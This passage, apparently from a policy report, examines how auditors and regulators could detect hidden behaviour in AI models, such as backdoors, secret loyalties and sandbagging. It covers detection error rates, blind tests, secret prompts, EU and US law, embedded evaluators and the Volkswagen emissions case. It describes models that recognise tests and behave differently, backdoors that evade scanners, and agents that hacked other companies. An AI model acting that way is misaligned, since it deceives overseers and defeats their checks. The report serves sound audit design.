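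Shenoy and colleagues found the same pattern in human auditors. On average, an auditor completely missed 74% of the sabotage in the projects they examined. Between four and five auditors had a chance to find each act of sabotage, so if their misses had been independent, about 24% of the acts would have escaped everyone. Instead, 16 of the 33 acts (48%) did. Some sabotage was harder to see, so extra people helped less than they would have if misses were independent. A different kind of auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, helped a little by fully identifying two acts that no human had even partially noticed.

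An auditor can measure this by running every method on the same test models and counting the models that all of them miss. Separate detection rates are not enough, because they don't show whether the methods miss the same models. For example, Microsoft's scanner missed two of the six small Qwen models, but ICLScan, a rival scanner, missed all six, so adding it would have caught nothing new. Lamerton and Roger's five black-box methods all found nothing until the auditor knew who benefited from the model's hidden loyalty. Before then, an audit that listed five clean results would have seemed more thorough than one that listed a single result, although the other four methods would have caught nothing more.

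It makes sense to combine methods that depend on different things, such as a scan for memorised triggers, a comparison with a reference model and a check of the training records. But a dishonest developer who supplies both the reference model and the records could falsify them together.

Combining tests also adds false alarms. If ten independent tests each flag 10% of clean models, 65% of clean models will fail at least one. An auditor who treats every alarm as proof of hidden behaviour will therefore accuse most honest developers, but dismissing alarms too easily loses the benefit of the extra tests.

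### Arguments that depend on several steps

Developers increasingly present their evidence as a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case about cyberattacks. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a reader would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion falls to about 48%.

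To conclude that a model has no hidden behaviour, the auditor may also have to assume that the test models resemble the real threat, that the audited model did not recognise the tests, and that customers receive the same model. A detection rate of 99% does little to support that conclusion if one of these assumptions is doubtful.

Barrett and colleagues note that their calculation assumes independent components, and that an argument with several separate lines of support could justify more confidence. They found the probabilities hard to defend, though trying to estimate them can improve a safety case. They also discuss making a weaker claim that the evidence supports more firmly. For example, a developer could say that a named scan found no short phrase that makes the model give nearly identical answers to different questions.

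### Hiding known models in the audit

Auditors can measure their own error rates by also auditing models whose status someone else already knows. A third party gives them the suspect model in a batch with clean models and models with planted behaviours, all under random names. The auditors judge every model before they learn which is which. A clean verdict on the suspect means little if they miss half of the planted behaviours, and so does an alarm if they flag half of the clean models, as AISI's blue team might have done.

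Testing auditors on a small batch of models leaves a lot of uncertainty about their error rates. Auditors who catch all of ten planted behaviours can be 95% confident only that their detection rate is above 74%. If they also flag none of ten clean models, their false positive rate could still be as high as 26%. With both rates at these limits, a clean verdict would lower a 20% probability of hidden behaviour to about 8%. To show a detection rate above 95% with the same confidence, they would have to catch 59 out of 59.

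Liu and Yang ran this kind of blind test. They mixed their 24 flawed models with 8 clean ones and did not tell the AI auditor that anyone had planted flaws. The auditor found nearly all of the planted flaws, but it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, while 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. Before the audits, Liu and Yang also found and fixed a problem with their tool, whose error messages could reveal the planted flaws. A chatbot is far more complicated than their models, but a blind audit of one could leak the answer in the same way.

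A planted behaviour can also show whether the method works on the particular model under audit. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes a check for whether a model's output at one point in a text wrongly depends on later text. The researchers inserted 24 known faults into each model to see whether the check found them. Without this step, they would have published three false clean verdicts on models that had not loaded properly. *CleanScore* (2026), which audits whether models have seen benchmark questions in training, goes further by training models on 100 of the questions and then running the same audit on those models.

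An auditor with white-box access could plant a behaviour in a copy of the suspect model and see whether the audit finds it. This would give a detection rate for the suspect model itself, though a quickly planted behaviour may leave unusually clear traces. The auditor cannot make clean models for comparison by copying the suspect, because if it has a backdoor, so does every unaltered copy. The clean models have to come from elsewhere, and a difference in style may then reveal which model is the suspect.

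Auditors can also measure false alarms with shuffled data. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method that searches for kinds of question on which a model makes more mistakes. The researchers randomly reassigned the mistakes, so any pattern the method then found was due to chance. In one setting, it still reported at least one pattern in 22.6% of shuffles, or 8.4% if the pattern also had to appear in a second set of questions. An auditor comparing two models' answers could similarly shuffle which model gave which answer.

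### Fixing the protocol and reporting the effort

An auditor who chooses the analysis after seeing the results can get almost any verdict. Twenty independent analyses, each with a 5% false positive rate, have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm on a clean model. An auditor who wants a clean verdict can move the threshold for raising an alarm. To prevent both, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors register their questions, measures and criteria for success in advance.

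Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to follow up new problems and explore without a fixed plan. The audit report should keep these findings separate from the results of the registered tests, because the measured error rates apply only to those tests. Liu and Yang similarly listed seven changes they had made before the first audit and two departures from the plan after it.

The report should also state how long the auditors worked and what they could examine. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with API access and largely accept what the company tells them. They may notice glaring problems, but according to the paper they cannot detect intentional concealment. The two highest levels aim to address deliberate deception by the company, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged that neither was feasible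 yet.

The report should also include unfinished tests. BAIT, another scanner in Microsoft's comparison, did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models, and an auditor could easily record this as "no backdoor found". Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest that every important record should state whether the test finished, what it covered and what the auditor left out. Their example is a web page monitoring system that stopped reading some files at a size limit. Its records were genuine but described only the first part of those files.

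### Keeping some tests secret

A dishonest developer cannot easily train a model to pass tests the developer has never seen. An auditor can therefore publish the general method but keep the prompts, random settings or some of the planted behaviours secret, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm and keep the key secret. This does not rule out evasion. In Haselhorst and colleagues' simulation, an attacker who did not know the auditor's prompts could still partly hide a working backdoor.

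Secret prompts also don't stay secret if the auditor sends them to the developer's servers. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on the prompts. They also suggest adding marker text to the prompts that would later reveal whether a model had trained on them. With an open-weight model, the auditor can avoid the problem by running the tests on their own machines.

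The main objection to secrecy is that it prevents outside scrutiny. An auditor could hide careless work, and an honest developer could not properly challenge a false accusation. This objection is serious when the whole audit is secret but much less so when only a few parts are, because the auditor can still publish the method and its error rates on the blind test models. The auditor can also publish a hash of the secret prompts before the audit and release the prompts after retiring them, so that anyone can check that they are unchanged.

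In the meantime, an independent body can inspect the secret parts. Brundage and colleagues propose an oversight body modelled on the one that supervises auditors of listed companies in the United States, with the power to examine audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. A developer could take a disputed alarm to such a body without seeing the prompts. The public would still have to trust the body's judgement until the prompts were published.

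## What regulators require now and what standard of evidence they could set

An auditor who needs a closed model's weights or training records can get them only if the developer agrees or a law compels the developer to provide them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had broad legal powers to compel such access since August 2026. But neither EU law nor the AI safety laws of California and New York require a developer to show that its model has no hidden behaviour. The evaluators who recently began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by agreement and have no legal right to stay.

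### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 92* of the Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check whether the provider is obeying the Act if the documents the Office has requested are not enough.

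The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's site. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that these powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information.

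The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for source code, weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. If necessary, it can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would help keep their test prompts secret.

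The regulation does not mention fine-tuning, but a right to the weights and to employee-level access should usually cover it. It does not mention training data either, because it deals with access to models, so the Commission would probably have to get training records through its separate power to request information. These powers are so new that courts have not settled how far they go.

Only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these rights, so an auditor working for a customer, a journalist or a rival company does not. A hidden behaviour justifies an evaluation only if it creates a systemic risk or suggests that the provider has broken the Act. A backdoor that sabotaged software for power stations might well qualify, but a loyalty that tilted shopping advice towards the developer's own products might not.

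The first formal investigations under these powers may be about misconduct in tests. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the AI Office was looking into Anthropic and OpenAI after their agents hacked other companies. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If the lawyers are right, the Commission might also have trouble getting unreleased checkpoints, which an auditor may need as reference models.

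### What the EU's code of practice adds

Companies can sign the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over a model.

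Several of the code's provisions bear on hidden behaviour, although it is not a separate item on that list. Signatories must use testing methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging, and the code gives fine-tuning as an example. They must protect training from sabotage, normally by checking the data for signs of tampering. They must also guard against insiders, explicitly including senior management, though it is hard to see how a company would do this if its senior managers were planting the behaviour.

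Before release, the code's signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators and give them adequate access, including to activations and relevant training data "where appropriate". That qualifier lets a developer argue that a particular evaluator doesn't need the model's internals. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

A developer can also skip outside evaluation if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. To qualify as similarly safe, the new model must score at most negligibly higher on relevant benchmarks and have no known difference that would materially increase the risk. Sandbagging would make the score condition easier to meet, and a backdoor that the developer hasn't discovered is not a known difference. The similar-safety exemption is therefore poorly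 suited to hidden behaviour, although the code's rules on testing should catch some of these problems.

The code requires the developer to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The developer may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days.

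### American laws and proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework. When they release a model, they must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law does not require them to use any.

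SB 53 covers hidden behaviour indirectly. Developers must report certain safety incidents to the state, including some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls. They must also not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer that knowingly released a model with a dangerous backdoor and denied the danger could therefore face a penalty of up to $1 million. The law also protects employees who report such dangers, and an employee may be the only person who can prove that the company planted the hidden behaviour. But "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and many secret loyalties would fall well short of that threshold.

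New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It closely resembles California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. It also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Neither state gives an auditor the right to demand weights, fine-tuning or training records.

A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go much further. It would require developers of the largest models to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over code, training data and weights on request. The programme would test for scheming, among other dangers. For now, the main federal commitment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies pledged to work with independent auditors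 or evaluators.

| Law or proposal | Does it reach hidden behaviour? | Weights | Fine-tuning | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and 2026 regulation | If it creates a systemic risk or suggests a breach | Commission can demand access | Not named, probably covered | Through requests for information |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Sandbagging and data tampering | Internals, where appropriate | A suggested test method | Relevant data, where appropriate |
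| California's SB 53 | Through incident reports and the ban on false statements | No right | No right | No right |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much as in California | No right | No right | No right |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (proposed) | Yes, where it amounts to scheming or another listed danger | Government could demand them | Not named, possible with the weights | Government could demand them |

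### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave what it calls "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Evaluators can instead examine the material and publish their conclusions. The team's six members have company equipment, office space and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to remove sensitive information.

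These redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company. According to the study, METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

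METR still disagreed in public under this arrangement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had less freedom a few months earlier, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report on the model before publication (METR, 2026).

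OpenAI announced its own programme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months to look for models that try to undermine their own or their successors' training or oversight (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of access in unusual detail. For six weeks, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and examine transcripts, safety documents and some internal tests. OpenAI covers computing costs but does not pay Transluce. OpenAI must approve the staff and can refuse requests for more access, though Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI can also request redactions, and Transluce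 may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full report.

The access that Transluce lists does not include weights or training data, so its staff could not scan a model, fine-tune a copy or check how it was made unless OpenAI agreed to more. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but welcomes the choice of assessors, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to let them in.

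Evaluators inside a company could help check a claim that nobody there planted hidden behaviour in a model. They can observe how staff change models during training and may meet people who know if it happened. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some failures arise during development and that tests of the finished model come too late to catch them. But a few evaluators can't watch every training run, and an executive who knew of hidden behaviour could hide it from them.

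### Levels of assurance

Because access varies this much, two audits that both find nothing can support very different conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference clear to readers.

At AAL-1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on the company's own information. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for developers whose models are no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on what the company tells them, and look at the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally.

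At AAL-3, auditors would take still less on trust and try to guard against deliberate deception. At AAL-4, they could rule out any deception by the company that would materially change their conclusions.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant for cases such as a developer suspected of planting a secret loyalty. No auditor can yet provide that level of assurance, even if a regulator demanded it. Even a successful AAL-4 audit would not show that a model has no hidden behaviour, because an honest company may not know that an outsider poisoned its data.

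Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the conditions they were based on change, for instance when the model is updated. This matters especially for backdoors, because ordinary reinforcement learning strengthened a weak backdoor in an experiment by Lai and colleagues. A certificate should therefore name the exact version of the weights it covers.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

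Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently when tested. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official laboratory test from readings such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

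The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group whose study exposed this, expected American diesels to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University to drive three cars with measuring equipment in the back. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

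The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled nearly 500,000 cars for a software update, but California's regulator tested the cars again and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation. It later said about 11 million cars worldwide had the deceptive software.

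The tests then became harder to anticipate. The US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions without revealing them in advance. The EU, which had already been preparing road tests, began requiring them for new types of car in 2017. It initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable equipment is less precise. A 2018 law let the European Commission test cars itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 per car.

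Some lessons from the Volkswagen case apply to AI. A developer can build a model to pass a published test, so regulators should keep some tests secret and make them resemble real use. The West Virginia engineers did not need Volkswagen's permission to test its cars, and regulators should likewise protect outsiders who test AI models without the developer's permission. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for researchers and auditors acting in good faith.

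Volkswagen's cars polluted too much on nearly every ordinary drive, so anyone who measured their emissions on the road would have noticed. A sandbagging model is similar because it performs worse in the test than elsewhere. But a model with a secret backdoor trigger behaves well both in the test and in ordinary use, so the equivalent of a road test would not expose it. Car regulators also had a legal limit in grams per mile, whereas nobody has a comparable measure of a model's loyalty. Once researchers had the engine software, they could find the code that detected a test, but nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

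### Five standards a regulator could set

Regulators could ask for quite different kinds of evidence.

| Standard | What someone must show | Who bears the burden of proof | Cost | Deceit it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of tests | The developer publishes what it tested and what it found | The regulator, who must prove a statement false | Low | Weak tests, or results the developer leaves out |
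| No finding under a fixed protocol | The model passes tests that the regulator chose | The developer, but only for those tests | Weeks of work for each model | A model trained to recognise or pass the protocol |
| Minimum detection rate on blind test models | The auditor finds enough planted behaviours and few false ones, then finds nothing in the suspect | The auditor, for the error rates | High at first, because someone must build the test models | Behaviour unlike anything in the test models |
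| Safety case | The developer argues from evidence that the risk is acceptable | The developer | A lot of staff time and expert review | A false assumption, or evidence the developer leaves out |
| Verified provenance | Records show that the released weights came from the declared data and code | The developer | Record keeping from the start, plus extra computing | Poison in the declared data that nobody recognises |

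A disclosure requirement is closest to existing American law. It suits the claim "we looked and found none", and its main benefit is making a company commit itself in writing. If an employee later produces a test result that the company left out, a regulator can compare it with the published report. But a developer can comply by honestly describing a poor search. The requirement would be more useful if the report had to include each method's detection rate and false positive rate, or state that nobody has measured them.

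A fixed protocol makes results comparable between companies and stops a developer from choosing only the tests its model passes. It is also the standard most vulnerable to the kind of cheating Volkswagen used, where a product detects the test and behaves differently during it. The risk is greater if developers can run the protocol in private as often as they like. Keeping the prompts secret and limiting repeat attempts would help. The regulator would still have to keep updating the protocol, because a method that works on today's models may fail on the next generation.

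A minimum detection rate places a requirement on the auditor instead of the developer. The AuditBench results suggest that few current methods would reach a high rate for anything subtler than a fixed phrase. A regulator who required a 95% detection rate for secret loyalties today would probably have no qualified auditors. A lower rate that auditors can meet would be more useful, as long as the certificate states it.

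A government body could reduce the cost by maintaining one secret collection of test models for all auditors. It would have to replace the models regularly, since auditors would learn what to look for. It would also have to include clean models with odd but harmless habits, because such models misled the auditors in AISI's sandbagging game.

The European Commission already asks signatories to the EU's code for something close to a safety case. They must explain why a model's risks are acceptable, what safety margin remains, and under what foreseeable conditions the explanation would no longer hold. A safety case can combine evidence that no single test would provide, such as a clean scan, a comparison with a checkpoint, and records of who could change the training data. It also gives skilled critics specific assumptions to challenge, and a regulator without such critics would mostly be judging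 the quality of the developer's writing.

Provenance is the only one of these standards that directly addresses whether the developer put hidden behaviour into the model. Checking all of pretraining is not practical yet, but a regulator could start with post-training, which takes far fewer resources to check. A developer could still hide poisoned examples in the declared data, but this would leave evidence in a file that an auditor can read, which is riskier for the developer than leaving it only in the weights.

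These standards work better together. Disclosure could apply to every large developer, because it costs little. A blind-tested protocol would make sense for the most capable models. For models that a government uses in defence or critical infrastructure, it seems reasonable to also require verified post-training records, even if the government has to pay more or choose from fewer suppliers.

### Who has to prove what

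The burden of proof has to depend on who can produce the evidence. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model has no hidden behaviour, so if a regulator required developers to prove it, no such model could be sold. But if the regulator had to prove that a hidden behaviour exists before it could act, a developer could defeat most audits by withholding the weights.

Developers know what tests they ran, what data they used and who worked on the model, so regulators can fairly require them to prove those things. Auditors are responsible for their methods, so they should have to demonstrate their error rates. If an audit raises an alarm that persists after a second check, the developer is in the best position to explain it. Regulators could then treat an unexplained alarm as enough reason to delay a sale but not to impose a fine.

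Regulators can apply effective pressure by delaying approval. Volkswagen kept offering technical excuses for its cars already on the road, and gave in only when approval of its new models was at stake.

The regulation of July 2026 lets the European Commission keep a model off the market in urgent cases, before opening formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider broke the AI Act. This gives the Commission some of the leverage it would have if the Act required it to approve each model in advance. Before imposing a fine, it must give the company at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings. A statistical alarm from a backdoor scanner would be weak evidence for a ban, since scanners also flag clean models. A trigger that reliably made the model produce insecure code in front of the Commission's experts would be much stronger evidence.

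### The dispute over strict standards

Developers have reason to limit access, because weights are valuable and every additional person or machine with a copy creates another chance of theft. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, compares the security risks of different kinds of outside access. Evaluators can reduce these risks by working on the developer's premises, as METR does, but they then depend on equipment the developer controls. Secrecy is a weaker argument for redacting an audit's methods and error rates, because these reveal little about how to build a competing model.

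A company that spends billions on training can afford a few dozen test models and some extra computing, but a start-up or university may not be able to. The EU's code lets smaller firms report in less detail and ask the AI Office for help. A threshold based on computing power or revenue is also meant to ease the burden on smaller developers, but it can miss a small company that fine-tunes someone else's large model, which is a cheap way to plant a backdoor.

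Open-weight developers can argue that they already offer more than any regulator demands of closed developers, since anyone can scan, fine-tune and compare their models indefinitely. This is a good argument for lighter requirements on access to weights, but not for an exemption from provenance rules, because most publish neither their training data nor their records. Mistakes in open-weight models are also harder to correct, because a company can switch off a faulty model on its own servers but can't recall downloaded copies.

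Foreign models raise a similar difficulty. The EU's rules cover companies based anywhere, and fines can hurt those that sell in Europe. The rules have much less effect on a Chinese laboratory that publishes weights online and has no European business. Strict rules could reduce safety if they drive customers from audited domestic models to unaudited foreign ones. A government can avoid part of this problem by requiring the same evidence for any model it uses, whatever its origin. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, especially in health and defence.

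Auditor independence may be the hardest practical problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with such ties would have to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives METR. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic on the warning threshold, which weakens the strongest version of this criticism, but Anthropic could still withdraw METR's authority.

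Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. All four of OpenAI's assessors would have such a contract to declare. Reading the rule strictly would exclude many of the people who know most about these models, but reading it loosely would let companies influence who audits them by choosing whom to invite as assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, disclosure of financial ties, and new ways of paying auditors so that they depend less on the companies they examine. Funding audits through a levy on all large developers, with the regulator choosing the auditor, would deal with the payment problem but not with conflicts of interest that come from friendships.

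Critics of certification also worry about false reassurance. Volkswagen's diesels had official approval throughout the years they broke the law, and the approval probably made customers less suspicious. An AI certificate could do the same if people read "passed the audit" as "has no backdoor". Refusing to certify anything would be worse, because customers would have only the developer's word. A regulator could limit the damage by forbidding developers from advertising a model as free of hidden behaviour, and by requiring them to state which version the auditors examined, what they looked for, how often their methods find such behaviour in test models, and what the developer refused to show them.
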